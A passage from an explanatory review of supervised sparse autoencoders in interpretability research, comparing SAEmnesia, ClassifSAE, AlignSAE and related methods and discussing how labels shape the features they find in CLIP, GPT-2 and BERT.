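To fix this, they used the SAE only to find the patches that contain the object, then replaced each of those patches' activations with those of another patch from the same picture. Applied to SAEmnesia, this cut the defects to 15.5% and raised accuracy on styles from 88.5% to 98.0%, while erasure fell slightly, from 94.7% to 91.4%. The labels had given SAEmnesia good detectors, but the detectors' directions weren't good for editing activations. ClasSAE's tests could miss a similar problem because they measure only classification accuracy, and an edited vector can give the right prediction even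 if CLIP would never produce that vector.

### Learning from the model's own predictions

ClassifSAE applies a similar idea to text, but takes its labels from the model it is meant to explain. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) trains it on language models that sort texts into classes, such as kinds of news. A small classifier, trained at the same time as the SAE, learns to reproduce the language model's decision from a subset of the features. If the model mislabels a business story as "sports", ClassifSAE is trained with the label "sports". The features are therefore meant to explain the model's decisions, right or wrong, as in CRAFT.

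Le Bail and colleagues tested it on seven language models and four data sets, with 20 concepts each time. For all seven models, the sentences that activated a concept were more alike in meaning than with a TopK SAE. Removing an active concept changed the prediction more often for six of the seven. With BERT, the rate rose from 2.0% to 9.9%. The best competing method, HI-Concept, reached 29.7% for BERT, but its concepts were less coherent.

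Even when labels guide the training, a class can still have several features. Among the concepts for news stories were technology companies and a separate one for cybersecurity and spam. The language model itself may divide the classes into finer topics, but the training also encourages the split. ClassifSAE penalises any feature that fires on more than 10% of the texts in a batch. The news data set has four classes, so if they are equally common, a feature for a whole class would fire on 25% of the texts and be penalised. Le Bail and colleagues found that the penalty made the concepts more coherent, but we can't conclude from this that the model has no whole-class features.

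### Structure that comes from the labels

With any method that uses labels, the match between features and labels may come from the training rather than from how the network organises information. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reserved one feature for each of six kinds of fact about invented people, such as their university or birth date, and left 10,000 others unassigned. By switching from one reserved feature to another, they could make the language model GPT-2 answer with a different kind of fact in 94.8% of cases. They note that the training objective produced the one-to-one match, and that GPT-2 needn't organise the information this way. The experiment shows only that GPT-2 held the information in a form that a simple encoder could separate.

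El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, go furthest by fixing which features are active for each prompt. They list concepts, such as "blond hair" or "holding a gun", and reserve ten numbers in the code for each. A concept's ten numbers take the same learned values whenever the prompt contains it, and are zero otherwise. Training learns only those values and the decoder. Swapping the numbers for brown and blond hair changed the hair colour in all of the more than 50 pictures they checked, though other details sometimes changed too. The method is useful for editing, but it can't find unexpected concepts because the researchers choose them all in advance.

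*Semi-Unified Sparse Dictionary Learning with Learnable Top-K LISTA and FISTA Encoders* (2025) warns that introducing labels too early can make codes fit the training labels and lose structure that would generalise. It therefore describes training without labels first, then gradually increasing their influence. SAEmnesia and AlignSAE also begin without labels, whereas ClasSAE uses them from the beginning.

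Labels can't impose arbitrary structure, though. When Stępień and colleagues shuffled the labels, the class assignments hardly agreed with those from new photographs, so the assignments ClasSAE makes with the real labels must reflect differences that CLIP's vectors already contain. The vectors contain many other differences too, and the labels determine which ones the SAE favours. CLIP learned from captions, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes are only one of many ways to divide up what it represents. Sorting the same photographs by colour or setting might produce an equally convincing set of features.

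ClasSAE's budget affects the answer more directly. Because the researcher fixes the average number of classes per feature, finding that features belong to 40 classes on average would not be evidence about CLIP. Training can still reveal how unevenly the budget is spread across features. In a separate experiment with DINOv3, for instance, one feature for Siamese cats had a budget of 1 and another had a budget of 8. The second was shared more widely and matched the cat's position in the picture less precisely. Repeating the training with several budgets would show whether the same features always belong to many classes.

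A researcher who wants to erase a known class may not care where the structure came from, as long as the edit works better than simpler methods. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation in which two such methods, prompting and fine-tuning, each steered a language model towards a known concept better than an SAE did. But an SAE trained to have a church feature can't show whether the classifier itself has one. The tower feature is more interesting here because "tower" isn't one of Imagenette's labels. If ClasSAE were trained on SALVE's activations and assigned one feature to both churches and column-shaped pumps, the labels would have encouraged that feature to respond to those classes, but not to towers as such.
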